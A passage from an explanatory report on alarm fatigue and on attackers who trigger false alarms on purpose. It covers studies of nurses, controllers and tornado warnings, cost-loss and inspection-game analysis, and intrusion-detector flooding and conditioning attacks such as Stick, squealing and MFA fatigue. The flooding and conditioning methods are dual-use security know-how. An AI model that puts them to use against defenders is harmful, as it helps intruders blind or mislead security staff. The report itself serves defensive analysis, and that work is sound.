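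The Bonafide group then ran a larger study, described in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit and recorded 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. This time they could account for other factors, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

Nurses' median response time was about 10 minutes, but they reached a child with a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes. They took 3.5 minutes when they had only one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. They were also about twice as fast if an earlier alarm from the same child had needed action. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The hospital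 took this as a sign that they were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. They probably were, but there were only 50 such alarms, and the average could hide one that was answered too late.

The larger study doesn't rule out conditioning that builds up over a nurse's career. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes, and the others in 8.8. The experienced nurses had presumably heard far more pointless alarms, which a count of the last two hours would not capture. They may instead have become better at judging which alarms could wait. These explanations are hard to separate because part of learning the job is learning that most alarms don't matter.

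### Controllers who kept responding, and people in the path of tornadoes

Air traffic control is the clearest case in which researchers looked for a cry-wolf effect and didn't find one. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may be about to get too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts from five American facilities, and 47% of the alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one or respond to it late, and aircraft there didn't get too close any more often.

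*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covered several kinds of alert, found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts. This is limited evidence of fatigue, since many of the alerts were very brief. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert went off. They were already watching the aircraft, so they didn't depend on the alert to notice the problem.

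That makes the study less reassuring for a guard whose only information is a light on a panel. The study also compared only five facilities, and if a false-alert rate of 47% had already made controllers everywhere a little slower, the comparison might not show it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* examined a laboratory version of a similar job and found that student pilots complied less with cockpit traffic alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms.

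Tornado warnings are a harder case, because most people who receive one can't see the tornado. In the United States, about three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act beforehand.

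Survey results are less clear. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves when a warning came. But a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict what residents thought it was, so if false alarms changed their behaviour, it was not because they knew the actual rate. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, in which a county's false-alarm rate did not predict protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

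The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, so the Simmons and Sutter result probably deserves the most weight. But it compares places, and places with many false warnings might differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier there. The studies leave a cry-wolf effect for tornadoes plausible but don't establish its size.

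### The same false-alarm rate can have opposite effects

Whether people understand why an alarm was false may partly explain these mixed results. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 people in a driving simulator, most of them with a collision warning. One group got its unneeded warnings when something visible but harmless happened ahead, such as a car parking, while another got them at seemingly random moments. In both groups, only 29% of the warnings were about a real danger.

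Drivers braked after 82% of the understandable warnings and 35% of the random ones. When a real hazard developed, drivers who had received random warnings braked less and were more likely to swerve. Those given understandable warnings braked more often than drivers whose system had never been wrong, and they trusted their system about as much. When a hazard appeared very suddenly, the type of warning made no clear difference. Lees and Lee caution that the study could detect only large effects, but the results still count against any theory that the false-alarm rate alone determines how people respond.

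To a guard, an induced alarm that leaves no trace looks just like one of the random warnings in the driving experiment, which damaged trust the most. If the guard in Athens had found a cat on the balcony, he might have kept trusting the sensor. He might also have blamed the cat for every later alarm, a mistake that participants in the driving experiment had no chance to make.

Whether people answer an alarm also depends on how easily they can check it. In other laboratory experiments, most participants skipped many alarms when half or fewer were valid. They skipped far fewer when they could look up whether an alarm was valid, even if that took some effort. Air traffic controllers could check their radar screens, and the students with the gauge could glance down at it. Checking is harder for a nurse in a corridor, who has to walk to the room, and it was harder for the guards at Y-12, who had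 a broken camera and a long trip to the fence.

People are less likely to answer an alarm when responding takes them away from other work, and more likely to answer when ignoring it could do serious harm. A nurse with four patients who answers every alarm at one bed leaves the other three alone, so ignoring some alarms may be best for the patients. Nurses still went quickly when the monitor showed a potentially lethal rhythm. Students in an experiment have much less to lose by ignoring an alarm, which may be one reason the cry-wolf effect appears so reliably among them.

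### Security analysts, and alarms that someone chose to set off

Like nurses, SOC analysts get many more alarms than anyone can answer properly, and very few of them matter. Neither the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues nor the alarm records from the supercomputing centre measured whether analysts become less careful after a run of false alarms. Lucas Layman and William Roden tested something close to this in an experiment published in 2023. They asked two groups of people to sort simulated network intrusion alarms into true and false. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86% were.

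The two groups caught about the same share of the real attacks. But the group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and when its members called an alarm real, they were wrong more often. This was partly because they had more chances to mistake a false alarm for an attack. The main effect was delay, much as it was for the students who stopped to check the gauge. A false-alarm rate of 86% would also be unusually low for most SOCs, and participants in an experiment don't have to repeat the task every night for a year.

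Almost all of this research is about accidental false alarms, caused by things like faults, coughs and passing aircraft. An attacker sets off false alarms to influence how people respond, and can exploit habits that serve nurses well. If staff respond slowly to one kind of alarm, the attacker can imitate that kind. In the larger hospital study, nurses became a little slower with every hour of a shift, and an attacker who has noticed something similar in a guard can wait until the shift is nearly over.

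Repeated unexplained alarms at one door can also be a reason to check that door more carefully, as they should have been in Athens. But none of the experiments above tested whether people keep answering alarms for longer when they know the false ones might be deliberate.

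## When does loosening a response make sense, and how can an attacker exploit that?

Loosening a response makes sense when responding to every alarm costs more than the losses it prevents. That depends on the proportion of alarms that are real, which an attacker can lower by setting off false ones.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a response costs C each time it fires and prevents a loss of L if the alarm is real. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so responding is cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L.

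Meteorologists use this rule to decide when a weather warning is worth issuing. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, C is $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, L is $600. The villagers should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine cries in ten could be false. In the story, they stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith treat the boy as an honest forecaster, although the villagers had good reason to think he was making it up.

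Security operations centres face the same kind of choice because, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out, a missed attack and a needless investigation cost different amounts. Suppose a company has an automatic response that takes its order system offline whenever a detector reports an intrusion. Each shutdown costs $10,000 in lost business, and an unstopped intrusion costs $500,000, so the cut-off is 2%. The detector raises 20 alarms a year, one of them real, so p is 5% and the response is worth having. It costs $200,000 a year and prevents a loss of $500,000.

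The company would be right to switch off the automatic response if an intrusion cost only $150,000. The cut-off would then be 6.7%, and one real alarm in 20 would be too few to justify the shutdowns. Switching off also makes sense when p is low enough. At the American supercomputing centre, where 0.01% of alarms were linked to a successful attack, responding to every alarm would be worthwhile only if each response cost less than $50, even if stopping each of those attacks prevented a $500,000 loss.

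Roulston and Smith give another good reason to raise a threshold, which is the cry-wolf effect. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. If responding costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the original rule would have forecasters warn at the slightest risk, but with the cry-wolf effect included, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. Adjusting the threshold helped little, though, when confident forecasts were rare and people had little patience with false alarms.

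### How 31 induced alarms reverse the answer

An attacker who wants the company to switch off its automatic response can induce false alarms until p, the share of alarms that are real, falls below 2%. The company already has 20 alarms a year, one of them real, so 30 more would bring p to exactly 2%, and 31 would bring it to 1.96%. With 31 added, the manager who reviews the log finds that the company has spent $510,000 on shutdowns to prevent a loss of $500,000, and switches the response off. In general, if there are N alarms a year and R of them are real, the attacker has to add more than R × L/C − N false alarms, where L is the loss prevented by responding to a real alarm and C is the cost of a shutdown.

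The manager's arithmetic is correct, but it treats all 51 alarms as equally likely to be real. Each of the original 20 still has a 1 in 20 chance of being real, and responding to them is still worth $300,000 a year after costs. If the new alarms have something in common, such as the same server or the same hour of the night, the company can consider them separately.

A burst of unexplained alarms is evidence that someone may be causing them, so the defender should not simply add an exclusion for that server. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a fault will cause a burst like this one and a 1% chance that an attacker will. If a burst happens, the chance that an attacker caused it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A fault is still much more likely, but 9% is more than four times the cut-off.

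The 9% chance that an attacker is behind the burst can help the company decide how much to spend on the whole episode. The chance that the next alarm is the real attack may be lower, because an attacker may set off many more alarms before striking. If the company drops its response, an attacker who has been waiting for that will presumably strike, so the expected loss is 9% of $500,000, or about $45,000. The company could spend that on four more shutdowns or one thorough investigation.

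The investigation is usually the better choice because it can change the odds that a fault, rather than an attacker, caused the burst. Suppose a technician runs a test that detects 90% of faults, and it finds nothing. The chance of a fault that could explain the burst falls from 10% to 1%, so an attacker is now as likely as a fault.

Both starting figures are invented, and the answer depends on the ratio between them. If faults were 100 times as likely as attackers to cause such a burst, the chance of an attacker would be about 1%, and the expected loss of $5,000 would be less than the cost of one shutdown. A company can estimate from its maintenance records how often faults cause bursts, but it will mostly have to guess how often attackers do, because successful attacks look like faults in those records.

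Game theorists have studied a more general form of this problem, in which a defender learns from an opponent who knows that the defender is learning. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two sites. The sites are worth the same to the defender, but site A is worth three times as much to the attacker as site B. A defender who knew this would guard A three-quarters of the time. An attacker who behaves as if the sites were equally valuable teaches the defender to split the guard's time evenly, then attacks A, which doubles the defender's expected loss.

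Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that an opponent can always work out a pretence that is the best available or close to it. As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy for using what it learns. In the example, the defender could guard B slightly less than half the time. An attacker pretending to value the sites equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretence, and would gain less than by being honest. However, they assume that the attacker never drops the pretence, whereas in an alarm-fatigue attack the attacker drops it once, when the response is off.

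Randomness also helps the defender. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit a defender who relies only on past frequencies, so that the defender's losses keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. If the defender adds some randomness to its choices, its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, even when the attacker can adapt to all the defender's past choices. But this guarantee covers only long-run averages, so it may not help a company that couldn't survive one large intrusion.

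### Paying for alarms that nobody believes

Even if the manager strongly suspects an attacker, the 31 extra shutdowns still cost $310,000, more than the $300,000 that the response was worth in an ordinary year. This is attrition, and better statistics don't reduce the cost. Even when a company is certain it faces an attacker, 50 shutdowns to prevent one intrusion cost as much as the intrusion would. Taiwan was in a similar position when it stopped sending jets to meet every Chinese flight.

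The attacker also risks exposure with each alarm. A camera might catch the burglar at the door, or an analyst might trace the network traffic. If the chance of exposure is q each time, the chance of staying hidden through 31 triggers is (1 − q)³¹. That is about 73% if q is 1%, 20% if q is 5%, and 0.1% if q is 20%. So a defender who properly investigates even one alarm in five can make the tactic very dangerous for the attacker, provided a proper investigation would reveal the cause.

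The formula assumes that the risk is the same each time and that one escape doesn't affect the next. But a careful intruder may get better with practice, as the thief in Athens did. Exposure also has different consequences for different attackers. The police can arrest a burglar, but someone working from abroad may lose only an internet address. The company mainly needs to find out that someone is setting off the alarms deliberately, even if it never learns who.

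Making the response cheaper helps against both deception and attrition. Suppose the company can block only the suspicious connection for $500 instead of shutting down the whole order system. C/L falls to 0.1%, and the attacker needs to induce 981 alarms instead of 31. If each alarm carries a 1% risk of exposure, the attacker's chance of staying hidden through all 981 is about 1 in 19,000.

| | Ordinary year, $10,000 response | 31 induced alarms, $10,000 response | 31 induced alarms, $500 response |
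|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms (one real) | 20 | 51 | 51 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 5% | 1.96% | 1.96% |
| Cut-off, C/L | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Cost of responding to all | $200,000 | $510,000 | $25,500 |
| Loss prevented | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Net benefit | $300,000 | −$10,000 | $474,500 |

The least disruptive responses are often ones that the company can quickly undo, but they also have to stop intrusions. If blocking the connection stopped only half of all intrusions, the attacker would need 481 induced alarms, which is still far more than 31. A high number of required alarms is also less of an obstacle to a program that can send triggers all night with little risk. If the chance of exposure were 1 in 10,000 per trigger, an attacker would have about a 91% chance of sending 981 triggers unnoticed. A company that makes its response less disruptive should therefore keep investigating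 some of the alarms.

### Ticket inspectors and the value of commitment

The cost-loss rule was designed for weather, so it doesn't account for attackers responding to what defenders do. Economists and mathematicians study this kind of interaction with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of what they cost. Under the cost-loss rule, the city should have dismissed them, but then nobody would have had a financial reason to buy a ticket.

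In Avenhaus's model, neither inspectors nor passengers can settle on doing the same thing every time. If every passenger pays, checking tickets wastes money, and if nobody checks, passengers stop paying. The two sides reach a balance when the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who cheat equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a $3 fare, a $60 fine and checks that cost $1.20 each, inspectors would check 5% of passengers and 2% would travel without a ticket.

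The cheating rate is the counterpart of C/L. It settles at the level where the inspector gains nothing, on average, from doing one more check or one fewer. For the company, this means p is partly the attacker's choice. If attackers know the 2% cut-off, the company can't assume that last year's 5% will still hold next year.

An inspector can do better by credibly committing to keep inspecting. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, false alarms harm both sides. If the inspected state always obeys the treaty, inspections produce only false alarms, so the inspector would rather stop, which gives the state a reason to cheat. If the inspector instead announces a false-alarm rate and promises always to verify at that rate, the state obeys as long as the rate is high enough. The inspector has to accept some false alarms because a detector that almost never raised one would miss too many violations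 to deter anyone.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this kind of commitment "leadership". Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calculates what leadership is worth when an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over two nights. If a theft succeeds, the inspector loses 1 unit. If the inspector catches the thief, the inspector loses half a unit and the thief loses 1. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first night with probability one-third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second night.

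Without a commitment, the thief tries to steal on the first night two times in three, and the inspector's average loss is two-thirds of a unit. If the inspector publicly commits to the same inspection odds, using a randomising device that the thief can verify, the thief does best to wait and steal only if the inspector has already used up the inspection. The inspector's average loss then falls to one-third of a unit. The inspector inspects as often as before, so the whole reduction comes from the commitment.

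In von Stengel's game, the thief doesn't steal while any inspections remain, then steals at every opportunity once they have run out. The thief can only count the inspections, whereas an attacker who can induce alarms can also use up the defender's responses. If a company budgets for 40 shutdowns a year, such an attacker has a reason to cause all 40 and then attack.

A better commitment, made in a quiet month, would be to keep the response on during any unexplained burst until an investigation has found the cause. An attacker who believed this would expect to gain nothing from the 31 alarms and would still risk exposure. But the promise is hard to make believable, because the manager who made it will have a $310,000 bill and could stop it growing by breaking the promise. An attacker who expects the manager to give in has good reason to keep triggering alarms.

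The company also needs to know that it can keep the promise. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) analyses an attacker who tries to cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. In one version, the defender must keep false alarms below a set limit even under the worst interference the attacker can manage. The company could similarly plan for the number of shutdowns a determined person could cause in a month, rather than the number that occurred last month.

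A completely fixed rule also has a weakness. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) warns that if a company sends all its investigators to its most valuable systems, an attacker can do as they like on the moderately valuable ones. Defenders can avoid this by committing to fixed odds and choosing at random, as von Stengel's inspector does. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) applies this idea to detectors by having the defender periodically pick a new threshold at random. Even attackers who know the odds can't be sure which threshold is in use at a given time.

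### What the calculation leaves out

The company's figure of 5% comes from only one real alarm among 20. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the true figure could easily be above or below the 2% cut-off. Most defenders have even less evidence because they have never had a serious intrusion, so their estimate of L may be no better than a guess.

The rule also assumes that every response is equally fast and good, no matter how many alarms came before it. That is roughly true of a program but not of people. In the guarded-site model of Bandlow and colleagues, operators who had lost trust in the system took 10 or 20 seconds longer over each alarm. At the highest alarm rate, this delay greatly reduced the chance that two operators would get guards to the intruder in time. It made no difference with three or more operators, who had time to spare. The values were again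 illustrative, but in a busy control room an induced alarm can do harm beyond the work of answering it, by slowing the response to the next one.

Operators' attention is also limited. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, model an attacker who sends many feints to hide a few real attacks. An operator who tries to inspect everything has too little time to judge any alarm correctly. In their simulations, the risk was lowest when the software highlighted only some of the alarms and let the operator ignore the rest. It can therefore make sense to ignore some alarms even when each would be worth checking on its own. But Huang and Zhu's attacker mixes feints and real attacks in fixed proportions and never reacts to the defence. A real attacker who worked out that the software highlighted every third alarm would try to time the real attacks so that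 their alarms were not highlighted.

Finally, the calculation assumes the company can revisit the decision to loosen every year, but exceptions in detection rules tend to accumulate and persist, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). In the worked example, the response lost $10,000 in the year of the induced alarms. If the manager switches it off and nobody reconsiders for three ordinary years, the company gives up $900,000.

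## How do attackers flood or condition computer network alarms?

The company in the worked example would have switched off its automatic response after 31 induced alarms. In March 2001 a programmer described a tool called Stick that could set off that many in about an eighth of a second. Around the same time, *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, by Patton, Yurcik and Doss, described a quieter method, in which an attacker repeats one kind of alarm until the administrator learns to dismiss it. Later detectors made floods harder to carry out but did much less to prevent the quieter method. There is little public evidence that attackers deliberately flood SOCs, though many SOCs look vulnerable.

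### Stick and the price of a fake attack

Stick exploited the way Snort, a free and widely used intrusion detector, worked in 2001. Snort compares network traffic with signatures, which are patterns that known attacks leave behind. At the time, it judged each packet (the small unit in which a network carries data) without considering what came before or after. This was fast, but a single packet only had to resemble an attack to raise an alarm. The sender didn't need a reply, so it could forge the return address. Snort's signatures were also public, so anyone could look up what would trigger an alarm.

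Stick read those signatures and produced imitation attacks to match them, in random order and from forged addresses. *Re: Stick DOS* (Cortez, 2001), a mailing-list post by its author, reports that the tool set off about 250 alarms a second. Snort used up all of its computer's processing power and began to drop packets, and a commercial detector, RealSecure, failed within two seconds each time. The author said that Stick was meant for stress-testing detectors, and offered the code to their makers before any public release. The FBI still issued a warning, which *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) says caused a media furore.

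Tedesco and Aickelin list three things a flood can exhaust: the detector's storage, the rate at which it can pass on alarms, and the analyst. Stick's reported successes were all against machines rather than analysts. A detector that is dropping packets may miss the real attack and so raise no alarm for a tired analyst to overlook.

### Squealing and the conditioned administrator

Patton and colleagues called their method "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. They built a tool that could imitate nearly all of Snort's signatures, several hundred in total, and tested it on Snort version 1.6.3. They never released it. Their paper lists five ways to use induced alarms:

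- hide a real attack among many fake ones
- forge the source, so that an innocent party appears to be attacking
- discredit the detector's records, so that they no longer count as evidence
- condition the administrator to ignore an activity, then use that activity to attack
- feed false data to a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like, a problem that belongs with detectors that retrain themselves

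The first attack relies on overload. The fourth, called a target conditioning attack, applies the method used on the gallery door in Athens to a computer network. The attacker repeatedly triggers alarms, and each time the administrator investigates, finds nothing harmful and marks the activity as a false positive.

Unlike the guard in Athens, a network administrator who decides that some activity is harmless can set a filter to exclude it. The detector then ignores that activity even if a more suspicious colleague takes over, and such exclusions can last a long time. But the attacker's job is harder in one respect, because the same filter has to match both the activity that looks harmless when someone investigates it and the real attack that comes later. A broad filter makes this much easier.

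Patton and colleagues showed that they could forge the alarms, but they didn't test whether this would condition administrators. They said it was difficult to know whether anyone was already using the method. They expected competent administrators to recognise Stick, because hundreds of different attacks arriving within seconds are hard to mistake. But a few alarms of one kind, spread over several weeks, would look like the ordinary faults and benign triggers that administrators routinely filter out.

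### What connection tracking changed

Snort's developers responded to Stick and a similar tool, Snot, in version 1.8. Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange three short messages to set up a connection before they send any data. Snort 1.8 tracked these exchanges and ignored TCP packets that didn't belong to an established connection.

Tedesco and Aickelin explain that an attacker now had to send at least three packets to raise such an alarm, and had to find a computer on the monitored network that would answer, which a firewall might prevent. Forging the return address also became much harder, because the answer goes to the forged address and the attacker normally never sees it. An attacker who uses a real address is more likely to be exposed with each alarm.

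Connection tracking doesn't cover every case. Some real attacks fit into a single packet, so their signatures have to ignore connection state, and some protocols have no opening exchange to track. Patton and colleagues had proposed tracking too, along with randomly changing the matching method so that attackers couldn't be sure what would set off an alarm, but they expected attackers to adapt to this.

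An attacker can also open a genuine connection and send something that looks like an attack, so that the detector correctly raises an alarm. Doing this 250 times a second from traceable addresses takes a lot of resources and is easy to notice, but doing it twice a week avoids both problems. Connection tracking therefore helps much more against overload than against conditioning.

### Limiting the rate without losing the real alarm

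Defenders can also handle a flood by limiting how many alarms the detector passes on, often with a token bucket. The bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate, each alarm uses one to get through, and the detector discards alarms that arrive when the bucket is empty. A full bucket lets a short burst through.

A simple rate limit on alarms can help the attacker. Suppose a detector passes on at most two alarms a second and an attacker sets off 250 a second. Once the detector has used up its allowance for bursts, fewer than 1% of alarms get through, and the alarm from the real attack has no better chance than the others. The detector discards the rest, which may include the evidence of the real attack, and the analyst sees little sign of the flood.

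Tedesco and Aickelin tried to avoid this with an attack graph, a map of the weaknesses an intruder could exploit on each machine and what each would make possible next. Their system gives every step on the map its own token bucket, so a flood of alarms about a web server can't use up the tokens for an alarm about the database behind it. The system counts the repeats it holds back so the operator can see that there were more. Alarms that don't match any step on the map get a separate limit for each signature.

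A test of the system used a recorded flood of about 7,300 packets a second from a contest at the hacking conference DEF CON. Each bucket allowed two alarms a second and a burst of 20. This cut the number of alarms from 300,741 to 696 and the log from about 475 megabytes to about one. The time needed to process the recording fell from 18 seconds to 13.

This is good evidence that the limit protects the machine. Tedesco and Aickelin also conclude that it keeps the alarms that matter, but their recording contained no real multi-step attack, so the test couldn't show that. The system treats all alarms about one step as identical, which they admit is unrealistic. An attacker who floods the system with alarms about the step they intend to use could hide the real alarm in the count of repeats, although the next step of the break-in might still show up. The system also needs a complete map, but defenders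 can't map weaknesses they don't know about.

A rate limit of this kind would not stop target conditioning, because an attacker who sets off one alarm a night stays far below a limit of two a second.

### Why ignoring some alarms can help

While rate limits deal with the computer's capacity, Huang and Zhu model the capacity of an operator who faces feints mixed with real attacks. The attacks arrive in sequence, and each alarm shows some details, such as which part of the system is targeted, but not whether the attack is a feint. The operator has to inspect the alarm for long enough to tell. If another alarm needs attention before then, the operator switches to it and leaves the earlier inspection unfinished.

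Their software highlights only every *m*th alarm, which gives the operator more time before the next interruption. In the version they simulated, alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate. If *x* is the time an inspection needs divided by the average gap between alarms, the chance of finishing an inspection is

e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

Suppose an alarm arrives every minute on average and an inspection takes two minutes, so that *x* is 2. The formula then gives these results:

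| Alarms highlighted | Chance of finishing each inspection | Inspections started per 100 alarms | Inspections finished per 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 14% | 100 | 14 |
| Every second | 41% | 50 | 20 |
| Every third | 68% | 33 | 23 |
| Every fourth | 86% | 25 | 21 |
| Every fifth | 95% | 20 | 19 |

An operator who tries to look at every alarm finishes the fewest inspections. Highlighting every third alarm works best here. If the software highlights fewer, the extra care given to each one no longer makes up for the alarms that nobody opens. In Huang and Zhu's simulation, risk likewise fell at first as the software hid more alarms, then rose again.

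They found an exception when the penalty for leaving an alarm undecided far exceeded the reward for a correct judgement. In that case, glancing at as many alarms as possible gave the lowest risk. This result is partly due to their totalling penalties per inspection, which made an inspection with two skipped alarms look worse than one with none.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) extended the model to industrial control systems. In one example, an attacker keeps entering wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The operator in this version becomes less efficient under stress, and the software learns which alarms to play down. In simulations, the software reduced risk by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alarm.

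The software's benefit disappeared when feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks and made up more than 80% of the total. When feints cost half as much as real attacks, an attacker with a fixed budget did best by using roughly equal numbers of each. Induced false alarms probably cost closer to a tenth, since the attacker only has to set off the alarm. If so, the software would help least against the attackers most likely to flood a network with alarms.

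Both papers rely entirely on simulations without human operators, and Huang and Zhu chose the costs and most of the other values themselves. The table depends heavily on the assumption that people abandon an inspection whenever something new appears. Some analysts surely do, but a SOC could get part of the benefit without any software by telling staff to finish their current inspection first.

### What attackers would find in a real SOC

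Yang and colleagues found that after the American supercomputing centre introduced automatic blocking, its router dealt with 45% of the network alarms. That left almost 13,800 a day. If all nine members of the team spent eight hours every day on nothing but alarms, they would have about 19 seconds for each one. This centre is unusually busy, as industry estimates put the average SOC nearer 3,000 alarms a day.

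Widespread internet scanning contributed to some of the SOC's worst days for alarms, without anyone trying to overwhelm its analysts. In early 2018, alarms rose sharply because a new variant of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, was scanning the internet for more victims. They peaked again in early 2022, partly because attackers everywhere were looking for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a common piece of software. An attacker who wanted cover on those days could have had it without triggering any false alarms themselves.

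The centre's records also show that induced alarms would be hard to identify afterwards. Many of its alarms came from failed attacks, which look the same as feints in a log, and the researchers couldn't explain 24% of the alarms between 2020 and 2022. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router.

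To limit the number of alarms, the centre's monitoring software merged many scans into single alarms and left out which machines the attacker had scanned. The researchers could recover that information only from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years. Merging alarms can therefore remove details that an investigator may later need, even when the real alarm gets through.

The attacker who broke into the centre's database server in November 2021 had scanned its network on five days about a month earlier. Each scan raised an alarm, and the targets included the database server. This was probably ordinary reconnaissance and not an attempt to condition anyone. But a successful conditioning attack would have looked the same to the centre, with five harmless-looking alarms followed by a real attack.

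Interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that many SOCs already have alarms that look harmless, so attackers may not need to create one. The "99%" in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives, but he said his team still had to look at them. In the accompanying survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion detectors overwhelming.

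One SOC had a customer that apparently sold drop-leaf tables. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The SOC couldn't turn the signature off because the site still needed protection from real attacks, so its analysts kept receiving alarms they had good reason to expect were false. A real attacker could hide among these alarms without having to trigger any false ones first.

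Other habits would help an attacker. Analysts regularly review alarms, sometimes with the customer, and adjust the rules to remove noise. At SOCs that work for outside customers, some analysts pass on almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or being fined, which shifts the flood of alarms to the customer. One team wasted time on strange traffic from a new security tool that neither they nor the networking staff sitting next to them knew about.

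Analysts may still be good at telling which alarms matter. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one SOC judged real alarms from their own workplace and were right in 83% of cases, but they could rarely give a correct reason. If they were relying on familiarity, an attacker could exploit that by making an alarm familiar, though the study didn't include alarms induced for this purpose. The study was also small, and some of the participants' skill may have been hard to put into words.

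### Are attackers flooding SOCs on purpose?

Several publications in 2026 described deliberate flooding as a current threat. The most influential seems to be a March article in The Hacker News (2026). It gives a hypothetical example in which a company receives thousands of crude phishing emails, and reports of them fill the SOC's queue. The flood hides a few carefully written messages to people with access to important systems. The article calls this a denial-of-service attack on the SOC and supports the claim with a general statement that SOC teams increasingly report such campaigns.

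Vendors stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. On the same day, the security vendor Security Arsenal presented it as the latest intelligence, with an example of an attacker who sends 200 suspicious items to a SOC that can investigate only 100 per shift. Aviatrix, which sells network security products, then wrote that security firms had observed a surge of these campaigns in early 2026 and that the campaigns had significantly delayed detection. Its sources include The Hacker News article and Huang and Zhu's simulation. The simulation dates from 2021, so it can't be evidence of a surge in 2026, and the article can't independently confirm the claim because the claim came from it.

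A search for the source of these claims found no incident report that gives a victim, named or anonymised, a date and a sequence of events. The scenario is still plausible, because phishing emails are cheap to send in bulk and any outsider can add to a SOC's queue if the SOC encourages employees to report suspicious emails. But a large phishing campaign will overload a SOC whether or not the sender means it to, so a long queue doesn't show intent.

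Broader industry reporting also lacks evidence that attackers deliberately flood alarms. In SecurityWeek's *Alert Fatigue Is Becoming a Security Threat of Its Own*, executives from security companies say that criminals' use of AI is increasing the number of alerts, and most of them recommend more automation, which their companies tend to sell. None describes a deliberate flood. The 2026 report from Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is better evidence because it draws on cases Unit 42 investigated. In 75% of those cases, the logs contained critical evidence of the initial break-in that the victim hadn't been able to use. Unit 42 blames complex, disconnected systems. Overload may have contributed to some of those failures, but even then the attacker may not have caused it.

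As with burglary, there may be real cases that nobody has recognised. Few organisations keep records detailed enough to show that one person caused both the earlier alarms and the intrusion, and those with such records have little reason to publish them.

The tactic is better documented against individual users. In September 2022 an intruder with a stolen password repeatedly tried to sign in to an Uber contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. According to Uber, the contractor refused the requests at first but eventually accepted one.

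## Are loosened detection rules ever tightened again?

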